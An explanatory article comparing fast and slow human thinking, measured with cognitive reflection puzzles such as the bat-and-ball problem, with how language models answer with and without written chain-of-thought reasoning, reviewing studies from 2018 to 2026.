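# Intuitive and deliberate reasoning in language models, and the comparison with human thinking

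## Fast and slow thinking in people, and how a language model answers

The bat-and-ball problem is a short arithmetic puzzle that psychologists use to tell intuitive answers from deliberate ones. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people first think "10 cents". But if the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1, and so:

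x + (x + 1) = 1.10

2x = 0.10, which gives x = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents. At 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick attributed the error to the numbers in an early passage that Drossbucket's *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018) reproduces. $1.10 splits naturally into a dollar and 10 cents, they argued, and 10 cents is about the right size for the answer. Frederick's *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005) then gave evidence that the wrong answer comes to mind first. Most of the wrong answers were 10 cents. People who got the puzzle right had often crossed out a 10 next to their 5, and nobody had done the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of other people would solve the puzzle, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%, presumably because they had noticed how tempting the wrong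 answer was. Frederick also tried a puzzle with the same algebra but no tempting wrong answer, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. People get that one wrong far less often (the bagel costs 12 cents), so weak arithmetic cannot be the whole explanation.

Frederick combined the bat and ball with two similar puzzles to make the cognitive reflection test, or CRT. One asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. The answer is 5 minutes, but 100 comes to mind first. The other describes a patch of lily pads that doubles daily and covers a lake in 48 days, and asks when it covered half. The answer is day 47, but 24 comes to mind first. Of 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates, 17% solved all three puzzles and 33% solved none. An intuitive error is the wrong answer that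 a puzzle brings to mind: 10 cents, 100 minutes or 24 days. Someone who answers "7 cents" to the bat and ball has made some other mistake. The difference matters for language models because a weak model can get a puzzle wrong without making the intuitive error.

### Two kinds of process

Dual-process theory is the view that human judgment draws on two kinds of process, one fast and automatic, the other slow and effortful. *Of 2 Minds*, an excerpt from Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, calls them System 1 and System 2. People use System 1 to read a billboard, hear hostility in a voice or answer 2 + 2, and System 2 to multiply 17 by 24. Most people have to work out the product, 408, by following steps they learned at school while keeping the intermediate results in mind. This takes so much attention that it would be unsafe to try while making a left turn in traffic. Practice can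 shift a skill from System 2 to System 1, which is why a chess master can see a strong move at once.

Evans and Stanovich (2013) give the most careful statement of the theory in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*. They write of Type 1 and Type 2 processes rather than systems, because "system" wrongly suggests two specific places in the brain, and because Type 1 covers processes as different as innate responses, emotional reactions and overlearned habits. Type 1 processes are all autonomous, meaning that they run whenever their trigger appears, without controlled attention and with little demand on working memory, the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information for a few seconds. Type 2 processes need working memory and involve what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, the ability to keep a supposition separate from what one believes. This lets a person ask "what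 if the ball cost 10 cents?" and follow the consequences.

The other features usually listed are typical of each type but don't define it. Type 1 processes tend to be fast, parallel and associative, and Type 2 processes slow, serial and rule-based, but a person can also reason through explicit steps quickly and carelessly. Error doesn't define Type 1 processes either, and Evans and Stanovich call it a persistent fallacy that intuition produces all the bad answers and reflection all the good ones. Intuition works well when a person has learned useful cues from practice, and badly when those cues are missing or someone has arranged them to mislead, as in a trick question.

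On their account, the two types work in sequence. A Type 1 process supplies a default answer, which Type 2 reasoning may then replace. Whether it does depends partly on the person's ability, their tendency to check, and how right the first answer feels, which on some tasks is unrelated to accuracy. (The psychologist Steven Sloman proposes instead that the two run in parallel and compete.) Some of the better evidence comes from experiments that occupy working memory. When people judge logical arguments under time pressure, or while holding something else in memory, they accept more arguments merely because the conclusion is believable. Their answers shift towards the intuitive one, rather than scattering as one would expect if the load only made the task harder.

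Critics accept results of this kind but dispute the mechanism. *Only One?* (2013), a reply to Evans and Stanovich, argues that a default answer with optional correction looks much like the single-process model Evans and Stanovich set out to oppose. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber began with a dual-process theory of their own, but by 2017 they had rejected its core assumption and placed perception and deliberate reasoning at two ends of one continuum. Kahneman himself calls the two systems "fictitious characters" and says that no part of the brain is home to either. These objections don't cast doubt on the crossed-out 10s in Frederick's margins, but psychologists have not agreed on what mechanism produced them.

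Moral psychologists also use the distinction between fast and slow thinking. Joshua Greene links utilitarian judgments to deliberation, and Jonathan Haidt holds that people mostly come up with their moral reasons after they have made a judgment.

### One token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text so far enters a neural network, nowadays almost always of the type called a transformer, and passes through a fixed stack of layers. At the end comes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the whole network again on the longer text. In the notation of Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, where TF stands for one pass that returns the most probable token:

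xₙ₊₁ = TF(x₁, …, xₙ)

xₙ₊₂ = TF(x₁, …, xₙ, xₙ₊₁)

and so on. Commercial products usually add some randomness to the choice, but the loop is the same.

In a single pass, an ordinary transformer can perform only as many successive steps of computation as it has layers, and a hard question gets no more steps than an easy one. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist who tested OpenAI's models up to ChatGPT-4, told Reese (2023), in *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down*, that such models have no internal reasoning loop and can only "intuit the next word in a sentence".

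Written text gets around this limit. A model that must give the price of the ball immediately has to do all the work in the pass that produces the number. If it first writes "let the ball cost x", then "2x = 0.10", each line becomes part of the input for later passes, and the last pass only has to halve ten cents. The text serves as working memory. *Galactica* (2022), which introduced a language model for science, noted early on that transformers lack an explicit working memory, which limits what a single pass can do, and that people also use a scratchpad when their own memory runs out. *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (2025) compares the process to read-write memory, since the model writes its state out as text and reads it back as input.

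Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a constant number of layers and constant numerical precision can solve only problems in the class AC⁰ if it answers directly. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits with a constant number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates, where the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length. If the transformer first writes T intermediate tokens, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, provided the size of its internal vectors grows with the logarithm of the input length. If the number of intermediate tokens also grows only logarithmically, the transformer can still solve only problems in AC⁰.

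They then trained small transformers on four tasks. Modular addition splits easily into parallel parts. The other three (composing permutations, repeated squaring, and evaluating a logic circuit) seem to require one step after another. On those three, networks that answered directly needed great depth or failed altogether, while networks that wrote out their steps succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold. The theorems concern what a network could compute with some setting of its weights, and a trained model may fall well short of that. The theorems also don't explain mistakes on the bat-and-ball problem, which takes so few steps that a large model could plausibly solve it in one pass.

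Some designs rely less on text. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) analyses networks that run the same block of layers L times before each token, and shows how the loops before a single token can replace L steps of written reasoning. More of the reasoning is then hidden from readers.

### Chain of thought, reasoning models and the two modes

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its final answer. At first, users had to ask for it, and by 2022 researchers had found that adding "let's think step by step" to a question improved the answers. Developers have since used training, usually reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that score well), to build reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought unprompted. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers that covered GPT-5.5 in mid-2026, gives the length as a few hundred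 to tens of thousands of tokens. OpenAI offers only a summary of the raw text, so outside researchers often cannot read the reasoning they want to study.

The same model can often answer either in instant mode, without a chain of thought, or in thinking mode, where it writes one first. This is convenient for experimenters, who can add or remove the reasoning while keeping the network the same. In practice, users can now choose among several levels of reasoning. OpenAI's guide lists effort settings from "none" to "xhigh", though the options vary by model, and Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026) reports four reasoning strengths for GPT-6.2, which reached ChatGPT on 23 November 2026. At the lowest strength, it scored 65% on professional tasks, up from 52% for GPT-6, so answers with little reasoning are improving too.

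With some recent models, the user no longer controls whether the model reasons before answering. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* describes a setting in which the Claude model determines, for each request, whether to reason and how much. Programmers can still turn thinking off on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but according to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 return an error if a programmer tries this. The simplest experiment would compare answers with and without reasoning, but under adaptive thinking the questions that receive no chain of thought are mostly the ones that looked easy, so the comparison would partly measure how hard the questions were.

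### Three readings of the analogy

People who compare language models to fast and slow thinkers may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

The behavioural reading of the comparison is that models make the same errors as people under the same conditions. Researchers can test this without looking inside a model, by checking whether it answers "10 cents" to the bat and ball problem yet gets the banana and bagel problem right. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) reports intuitive errors of this sort in OpenAI's larger GPT-3 models and hardly any in ChatGPT-4. The functional reading is that written reasoning does for a model what deliberation does for a person. It carries intermediate results, exposes a bad first answer and makes a better one possible. The process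 reading is that models contain two different kinds of process, as dual-process theorists believe people do.

A model can fit the behavioural reading without fitting the functional one. It might answer "10 cents" when told to reply at once and "5 cents" when told to reason carefully, which looks very human. But the words "reason carefully" may have marked the question as a trick, and the model might have answered "5 cents" even without the reasoning. Li and colleagues mention a finding that giving a model worked examples with incorrect reasoning steps can still improve its answers. Better answers after a chain of thought therefore do not, on their own, show that the content of the reasoning produced them.

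One can just as easily accept the functional reading without the process reading. A clerk who can only add single digits can still total a long column of figures by working on paper, without needing a second skill. Hagendorff and colleagues see language models in much this way. They write that generating the next word involves no deliberation, but that a chain of such words can serve as a System 2 process. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) builds the idea into its model of human social behaviour, treating intuition as an immediate response or a short chain of thought and deliberation as a long chain, with the same mechanism producing both. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) explicitly disclaims the process reading, calling the parallel "functional rather than mechanistic".

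Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) also use the terms only as metaphor in *Beyond "Hallucinations"*, but they liken language models in general to System 1 because both are fluent and lack self-correction. That description fits a model in instant mode much better than one that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers.

The failure of one of the three readings also does not rule out the others. A model that has stopped falling for trick questions no longer resembles people in its errors, but written steps may still help it with harder problems. According to the study of nudges, models set to high reasoning effort still make systematic errors, which do not always match human ones.

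Evidence that a model's instant and deliberate answers come from separate mechanisms would support the process reading, because Evans and Stanovich require the two types of process to engage distinct cognitive and neural systems. They also warn against confusing types with modes, which are styles of Type 2 thinking that vary by degree, from quick and casual to slow and careful. An effort setting that runs from low to high looks like a difference of mode. The process reading could still be right even though one set of weights produces both the instant answer and the long chain of thought, since one brain produces both intuition and deliberation, and training could have built separate mechanisms into one network. Only measurements of a model's internal activity could settle the question. If Mercier and Sperber are right about people, a model with a single mechanism would be more like us in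 that respect than a model with two.

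## How OpenAI's models did on cognitive reflection tests, 2018 to 2023

If the behavioural reading is right, a language model should give the same wrong answers to trick questions as people do. Hagendorff and colleagues asked OpenAI's models how long it takes for a cave to become half full of bats if the number of bats doubles every day and the cave is full after 60 days. The answer is 59 days, but 30 comes to mind first. GPT-1, from 2018, answered "a lot". GPT-2XL, from 2019, wrote that the colony would take 60 days to double in size. GPT-3-babbage, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, gave about 10 days, and the much larger GPT-3-davinci-003 gave "30 days".

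Only "30 days" is an intuitive error. To produce it, a model has to pick out the 60 and the "half" and combine them in the tempting way. The answers from GPT-1 and GPT-2XL suggest that they had not understood the question at all, and "10 days" is a mistake with no obvious source.

Nye, Tessler and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, gave the largest GPT-3 model Frederick's three puzzles, then changed the numbers in case the originals had been in its training data. When the bat and ball cost $1.10 together, GPT-3 answered that the ball cost 10 cents. At totals of $1.20, $1.30 and $1.70, it answered 20, 30 and 70 cents, so it had apparently subtracted the dollar each time. On eight versions of the lily-pad puzzle, it halved the number of days on four and gave no answer on the other four.

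On the machines puzzle, GPT-3 correctly answered "5 minutes" to the original, and it was still right when the researchers replaced the fives with any number from six to ten. From 11 onwards it gave the intuitive but wrong answer, "100 minutes". Someone who understood the puzzle would get it right with any of these numbers, so GPT-3's correct answers probably did not come from understanding it. Nye and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 often, but not always, made the same mistake as people. They compared the model to System 1 and added a small program as System 2 to check its output for contradictions. On short stories about people carrying objects between rooms, GPT-3 alone correctly located the object 29% of the time. When it only had to translate the sentences into commands for a program that kept track of everything, the two together answered all 200 test questions correctly.

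### The puzzles and the people

Hagendorff and colleagues prepared 50 new versions of each of Frederick's three puzzles. They wanted enough questions for meaningful statistics, and the training data for OpenAI's models probably included the classic puzzles and their solutions.

Type 1 puzzles are modeled on the bat and ball problem and depend on the phrase "more than". For example, a potato and a camera together cost $1.40, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, but people who simply subtract the dollar get 40 cents, the intuitive error. Type 2 puzzles are modeled on the machines and widgets problem. If 7 people take 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets, how long do 4 people take to tailor 4? Each person needs 7 hours to tailor a jacket, so the answer is 7 hours, but the matching numbers suggest 4. Type 3 puzzles, such as the one about bats in a cave, involve exponential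 growth. Something that doubles daily reaches half its final size one day before the end, but the intuitive error is to assume steady growth and halve the time.

Another 50 questions were semantic illusions, which contain a false assumption that is easy to miss. The classic example is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer "two", even though they know the Ark was Noah's. One of the new questions was about where on their bodies whales have their gills. Semantic illusions require no arithmetic, so they help show whether results on the CRT puzzles reflect more than skill with numbers.

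With an illusion, though, a wrong answer only counts as an intuitive error if the model has the information needed to avoid it. One question asked which famous artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid. A model that answered "Antoni Gaudí" might have overlooked the false location, or might have lacked the information that the church is in Barcelona. So after each intuitive answer, the researchers reset the model and asked about the fact directly, in this case where the church is. If the model got that wrong, they moved its first answer out of the intuitive category. They did not run this check on people, some of whom may not have known the facts.

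The researchers tested ten models: GPT-1, GPT-2XL, six versions of GPT-3, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. They turned off random word choice so that each model gave its most probable answer. They then scored every response by hand as correct, intuitive or atypical. "Atypical" covered all other wrong answers, including evasions and nonsense.

For comparison, they recruited 500 people online in June 2023 and gave each of them one question of each kind. They dropped 45 who admitted using a language model or other outside help, which left 455, or about nine people per question. These people solved 38% of the CRT puzzles, close to the 41% in Frederick's much larger sample, so the new puzzles were about as hard as the old ones.

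### From nonsense to intuitive errors to correct answers

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022), a longer preprint of the same study, also gives results for each type of puzzle. The table combines figures from the preprint and the published paper. Atypical answers make up the rest of each total.

| | CRT: correct | CRT: intuitive error | Illusions: correct | Illusions: intuitive error |
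|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-babbage | 15% | under 5% | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 4% | 70% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 18% | 72% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 74% | 24% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 88% | 10% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 26% | 64% |

The smallest models mostly gave atypical answers to the CRT puzzles. Babbage and curie look better than davinci-003 in the first column, but nearly all their correct answers were to type 2 puzzles. A model can solve those by repeating the number that occurs most often in the question, and both models tended to do that on every kind of task.

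As the models grew, they gave fewer atypical answers and made more intuitive errors. The three versions of GPT-3-davinci made intuitive errors on 70% to 90% of the puzzles, well above the human rate. On the price puzzles, davinci-003 gave the intuitive wrong answer all 50 times, while people gave it 60% of the time. Judged by its behaviour, davinci-003 therefore showed an exaggerated form of human haste, making the typical human error but almost never solving the puzzles as some people did.

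The errors then dropped abruptly. ChatGPT-3.5 solved 59% of the puzzles and ChatGPT-4 solved 96%. ChatGPT-3.5 still made intuitive errors on 15% of the puzzles, all of the machines-and-widgets type, where it gave the tempting answer to 22 of 50. It solved every price puzzle and made no intuitive errors on the exponential growth puzzles, though it got many of those wrong in other ways.

Earlier models had replied with a phrase or a sentence, but 97% of ChatGPT-3.5's responses and 85% of ChatGPT-4's included some written reasoning, although the prompts didn't ask for it. Only one of the human participants described their reasoning. On the bat cave problem, ChatGPT-3.5 set up an equation, took a logarithm and arrived at 59 days. The improvement might be due to this written reasoning, better intuition or familiarity with puzzles of this kind.

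### Could GPT-3 do the mathematics?

Hagendorff and colleagues think it unlikely that davinci-003 failed because it couldn't do the arithmetic, partly because the intuitive answers to the price and growth puzzles also require a calculation. For example, a model that answers "30 days" to a growth puzzle has correctly halved 60.

In an earlier preprint, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) used a different set of 150 puzzles and tried removing the features that prompt intuitive errors. On the original puzzles, davinci-003 made the intuitive error 87% of the time. It solved all the price puzzles when they removed the phrase "more than", 86% of the type 2 puzzles when they broke up the pattern of matching numbers, and 98% of the growth puzzles when they removed the doubling.

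This is good evidence that the wording of the puzzles drew the model to particular answers, but weaker evidence that the model could have solved them. Without "more than", a price puzzle becomes a plain subtraction, and without the doubling, half the time is the right answer. The changes made the tempting calculation correct, so the model's success shows only that it could carry out that calculation. Frederick's banana-and-bagel puzzle is a better control because it still requires the algebra.

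### Changing the instructions

Hagendorff and colleagues also tried to make davinci-003 deliberate by adding "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to each puzzle. The model then wrote out its reasoning every time, which it had never done before. Its intuitive errors fell from 80% to 29%, but its correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%. Atypical answers rose from 15% to 43%, because the model often set up its equations badly or solved them incorrectly.

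The effect also depended on the puzzle. Correct answers rose from 0% to 42% on the price puzzles, which suit algebra, but only from 12% to 16% on the exponential growth puzzles, where the model still gave the tempting answer about half the time. Even on the price puzzles, 44% of the answers were now wrong in some atypical way. So weak mathematics probably limited davinci-003, but it can't explain why the model's errors had clustered so tightly on one answer.

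The wording of the instruction may matter too. With the earlier set of puzzles, Hagendorff and Fabi used the vaguer "Let's think step by step". Given that instruction, davinci-003 answered 18% correctly and made the intuitive error on 71%. "Use algebra" had a larger effect, possibly in part because it names a method as well as asking for reasoning.

Because the ChatGPT models wrote out their reasoning unprompted, the researchers instead asked them for the shortest possible answer with no explanation, and both did so every time. ChatGPT-4's correct answers fell from 95% to 88%, and its intuitive errors rose from none to 10%. (The paper gives ChatGPT-4's score without the instruction as both 95% and 96%.) ChatGPT-3.5's overall score did not change significantly.

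The overall score was stable, but the preprint's figures for each puzzle type show two large changes. Without written reasoning, ChatGPT-3.5's score fell from 100% to 80% on the price puzzles and rose from 56% to 88% on the exponential growth puzzles. The growth puzzles have a very short solution (subtract one day from the total), and a model that writes out powers and logarithms has many more chances to make a mistake. ChatGPT-4 got all 50 growth puzzles right when it answered immediately.

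Examples helped davinci-003 far more than instructions did. The researchers placed up to 49 solved puzzles of the same type before each new one, without asking for any reasoning. On type 2 puzzles, accuracy rose from 2% to 92% after two examples. On exponential growth puzzles, it rose from 12% to 92% after seven. Accuracy rose most slowly on the price puzzles, from 0% to 78% after 30 examples.

This order matches the difficulty of the shortcut that solves each type. For type 2, one repeats the time stated in the question, and for type 3 one subtracts 1 from the total time. For type 1, the shortcut is:

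price of the cheaper item = (total price − price difference) / 2

That gives (1.40 − 1.00) / 2 = 0.20 for the potato and the camera. Because puzzles of one type are alike, a model could learn the shortcut from the examples without learning anything about how to recognize a trick question.

### Semantic illusions

Responses to the illusions followed the same sequence as responses to the puzzles, but intuitive errors appeared in smaller models. Curie made intuitive errors on 70% of the illusions and only 21% of the CRT puzzles, and even GPT-2XL made them on 34% of the illusions. The illusions require no arithmetic, which probably explains much of this difference. Recalling that whales have no gills may take a much smaller model than halving a number reliably.

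Davinci-003 made intuitive errors on 72% of the illusions and answered 18% correctly, compared with 64% and 26% for people. Its results were much closer to people's here than on the price puzzles. ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 pointed out the false assumption in 74% and 88% of the questions.

Davinci-003 again improved with help. When told to think carefully and check the question for invalid assumptions, it answered 54% of the questions correctly, up from 18%, and its intuitive errors fell from 72% to 28%. With ten or more solved examples, it got at least 64% correct. But all 50 questions contained a false assumption, so a model that objected to every question would have scored perfectly. The gains may therefore not reflect careful reading, even though the illusions, unlike the puzzles, can't be solved with a single formula. Ruling this out would have required including some sound questions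 and counting how often the model wrongly objected to them.

It is also debatable whether answering "Antoni Gaudí" is a mistake. Someone who asks who designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid most likely wants the architect's name, and people often let small slips pass to keep a conversation going. Hagendorff and colleagues make this point too, but add that a model that corrects false assumptions spreads less misinformation. Sacco (2025), in *Biases, evolutionary mismatch and the comparative analysis of human versus artificial cognition*, questions more generally whether abstract rationality is the right standard for people or models, since habits of thought that look irrational today may have helped people forage and live in small societies. The objection has some force for the illusions but much less for the CRT, where a ball that costs 10 cents contradicts the prices in the question.

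### Other tests from the same period

*Do Large Language Models reason like us?* describes how the cognitive scientist Stefano Palminteri's research group tested about a dozen models, most of them from OpenAI. The group wrote new versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test and the Linda problem, and presented them to models and people in the same way. In the original Linda problem, people read a description of a politically active woman and often judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

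The results broadly agree with those of Hagendorff and colleagues. The oldest models could not give sensible answers, the intermediate ones often made the same errors as people, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 did better than people. The intermediate models improved when they were asked to think step by step or shown a single solved example.

But the group also found differences that average scores can hide. Few of the models came close to the human mix of correct and intuitive answers, since most did either much better or much worse than people. The questions that people found hardest were not always the hardest for the models, though we would expect this if both used the same process. When the group retested ChatGPT and GPT-4 a few months later, the models' scores had changed, and not always for the better. OpenAI often updates its models without telling researchers, so a score like ChatGPT-3.5's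 59% describes the model as it was on the days of the test.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, appear to contradict the other studies. They tested seven models on 12 tasks from the psychology of judgment, including the Linda problem but none of the CRT puzzles, and ran each task ten times. Most of the wrong answers did not match the bias that the task is known to produce in people. GPT-3.5 gave the typical human error in 22% of its answers, the highest rate of any model, and other kinds of wrong answer in 44%. Only four of the 88 wrong answers from the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 were humanlike.

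Many of the other errors were ones that people rarely make. For example, in a task about which letters to turn over to test a rule, Google's Bard correctly arrived at letters 3 and 4 in its explanation but named only letter 4 in its answer. Models also made basic arithmetic mistakes. Psychologists have made easier versions of some of the tasks, which people solve more often. The models generally did no better on these versions, except on one task about the probability of having AIDS.

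Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi disagree with Hagendorff and colleagues less than it seems, because the two studies overlap mainly on models that had mostly stopped making the intuitive error that people make. In Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's data, about a third of GPT-3.5's wrong answers were humanlike. In Hagendorff and colleagues' data, the share for ChatGPT-3.5 on the CRT puzzles was a little over a third (15% of all answers were intuitive errors and about 26% were atypical errors). The share was much higher for davinci-003, at 84%, but Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi did not test that model.

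They did find that, with the normal amount of randomness left on, the same model often answered a task correctly in one run and illogically in the next. The 2023 study could not have revealed this, because Hagendorff and colleagues had turned the randomness off and taken one answer per question. Their 80% for davinci-003 is a proportion of puzzles, and it does not measure how likely the model was to give the intuitive answer on any one of them.

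These studies support the behavioural reading for a narrow range of models, chiefly the large GPT-3 models that came just before ChatGPT. Smaller models were too weak to reliably make the same error as people, and later models mostly avoided it. Hagendorff and Fabi also found mostly intuitive answers from models outside OpenAI, including BLOOM, which is openly available, and a small version of Meta's LLaMA.

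### The same puzzles in 2026

In October 2026, Yang, Tang and colleagues gave the 150 CRT puzzles to Jev, a model that chooses among listed options and writes no reasoning (*Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*). Jev picked the correct answer 99% of the time and the intuitive error 1%. The researchers also added a control missing from the 2023 study, a version of each puzzle in which the intuitive answer is right. Jev solved 96% of those, so it was not simply avoiding tempting answers. Its task was easier than the original, however, because it could check four given answers against the question instead of producing its own.

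Some recent models still make intuitive errors when they play a person. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) had models answer two short CRTs as simulated people, each assigned a level of cognitive reflection. One question asked how much dirt is in a hole 3 feet deep, wide and long. The correct answer is none, but the intuitive answer is 27 cubic feet. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave every simulated person full marks on both tests, including those it was supposed to play as unreflective. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro made some intuitive errors, but between 49% and 85% of their simulated people still got full marks, compared with under 10% of the 473 real adults in the study.

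## Whether correct answers come from deliberation, better intuition or familiarity with the test

ChatGPT-4 solved nearly every cognitive reflection puzzle in 2023, and so did Jev in 2026. There are three likely explanations. The models may deliberate, working through each puzzle in writing, which lets them avoid the tempting answer. Their intuition may have improved, so that the right answer now comes first. Or the test may be familiar, because their training data contained the puzzles and the solutions. Different explanations could hold for the same model on different puzzles, but they predict different results when a researcher changes the conditions.

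### What each explanation predicts

A model might be familiar with a test because it has memorized a particular puzzle and its answer, or because it has learned a procedure for a type of puzzle, such as "subtract, then halve".

| | Written reasoning forbidden | New wording and numbers | Trap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation | Intuitive errors return | Correct | Correct |
| Better intuition | Correct | Correct | Correct |
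| Memory of particular puzzles | Correct | Errors return | Answers the original puzzle |
| A recipe for the type | Correct | Correct | Applies the recipe anyway |

The last column does the most to separate good intuition from a recipe. To remove the trap, a researcher alters the puzzle so that the "intuitive" answer becomes right. With the bat and ball, new prices won't do it, because the tempting answer is always twice the price of the ball. The sentence itself has to change:

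A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together. The bat costs $1.00. How much does the ball cost?

Now x + 1.00 = 1.10, so the ball costs 10 cents. Anyone who has never seen the original will find this trivial. A model that recognizes the famous puzzle and applies its solution will answer 5 cents, which would make the total $1.05. This mistake would be hard to explain except by familiarity, since people tend to answer 10 cents even to the original, where the correct answer is 5. The other two puzzles are just as easy to alter. If 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, then 5 machines need 100 minutes to make 100 widgets, and a lily patch that grows by the same area every day covers half the lake on day 24.

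For their 2023 study, Hagendorff and colleagues wrote new puzzles, so memory of Frederick's originals can't explain ChatGPT-4's score. The model still solved most of the puzzles when it had to answer at once, so the researchers credit it with "well-developed intuition". But a recipe for this kind of puzzle would produce the same result, and davinci-003 had learned such recipes from a handful of solved examples. Jev's results are more informative because it wrote no reasoning and did almost as well when the tempting answer was right as when it was wrong. A model that always applied the usual recipe could not have done that. Better intuition is the best of the three explanations for Jev, though choosing from a list made its task easier.

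The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models sometimes write out their reasoning even when told to answer directly. An experimenter who sees only the final answer could easily mistake a deliberate answer for an immediate one.

Researchers call it contamination when test questions appear in a model's training data. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek v2.5 and other advanced models of the time outscored people on a published version of the CRT. Zhou, Wang and colleagues warn that the models may have been recalling answers to questionnaires in their training data, which would make them look more rational than they are. New questions help only for a while, because later models may be trained on them. Hagendorff and colleagues'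 puzzles are now several years old, and recent models may have trained on those too.

Translation is another way to reword a question without changing its logic. On *BrainBench* (2026), a set of trick questions about common sense, models scored an average of only 2.6 percentage points lower in Chinese than in English. The drop should have been larger if they had mainly memorized English phrasings. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 6 points higher in Chinese, possibly because the unfamiliar phrasing disrupted shortcuts it had learned from English text, but nobody has tested this explanation.

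### People who are right at once

According to the traditional account of the bat-and-ball problem, everyone thinks of 10 cents first, and those who answer 5 cents have corrected themselves. Frederick's crossed-out 10s fit this account, but they show only that some people changed their minds. They don't show how many people thought of 5 cents first.

The psychologists Bence Bago and Wim De Neys investigated this in *The Smart System 1* (2019) by having participants answer each puzzle twice. The first time, participants had a few seconds and had to hold a visual pattern in memory, which left little working memory for deliberation. The second time, they had no pattern to remember and no time limit. The puzzles had the same structure as the bat-and-ball problem but different contents, and Bago and De Neys excluded people who already knew the answer to the original.

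Most people were wrong both times, but many of those who were right in the end had been right the first time, so deliberation had not corrected their answers. Lucky first guesses are unlikely to explain much of this pattern, because it persisted when Bago and De Neys repeated the experiment with different answer formats, including one where people typed in a number. However, a few seconds may leave room for a little quick deliberation.

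De Neys revised dual-process theory to fit these results, most fully in *Advancing Theorizing about Fast-and-Slow Thinking* (2023). He rejects the assumption that some answers are available only to System 2. In his version, System 1 can produce several intuitions of different strengths at once, including "10 cents" and "5 cents". If one is much stronger than the rest, the person gives that answer. If two are about equally strong, the person feels uncertain, and enough uncertainty triggers deliberation, which continues until the uncertainty falls. The correct intuition gets its strength from practice, such as years of arithmetic at school. Training experiments support this. In a 2021 study, Boissin, De Neys and colleagues briefly explained the bat-and-ball problem to people, and many then began to solve new versions correctly even in their rushed first answer.

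This weakens any inference from a correct answer to deliberation. The inference assumes that intuition seldom gets these puzzles right, which is false even for people on the puzzle that made the assumption famous. The assumption is no safer for models. ChatGPT-4 solved 95% of its puzzles when free to write out its reasoning and 88% when told not to. Much like Bago and De Neys's quick solvers, it could already solve most of the puzzles without written reasoning, including at least 83 of every 95 that it solved with it.

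### Whether a model can only deliberate in writing

Some people would resist calling an instant answer from a model anything but intuitive, however good it is. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Deliberation takes several steps, each of which uses the result of the one before.
2. A language model can store intermediate results only in the text it writes.
3. So a model that answers immediately cannot carry out a series of steps.
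4. An answer reached without a series of steps is intuitive.
5. So a model that answers immediately can only be intuitive.

Premise 2 is false. Each layer of a transformer can use what earlier layers computed, so a network with dozens of layers can perform several successive steps in one pass. The bat-and-ball problem takes two steps, a subtraction and a halving.

Researchers have also observed such steps. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku for *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They had the model name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Before it produced "Austin", a pattern of activity that stood for Texas appeared inside the network. When they replaced this pattern with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model had worked out the state first and then used it to find the capital,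 all in the pass that produced the answer. (Probes, which later research has used to look for a coming answer inside a model, are a separate kind of evidence.)

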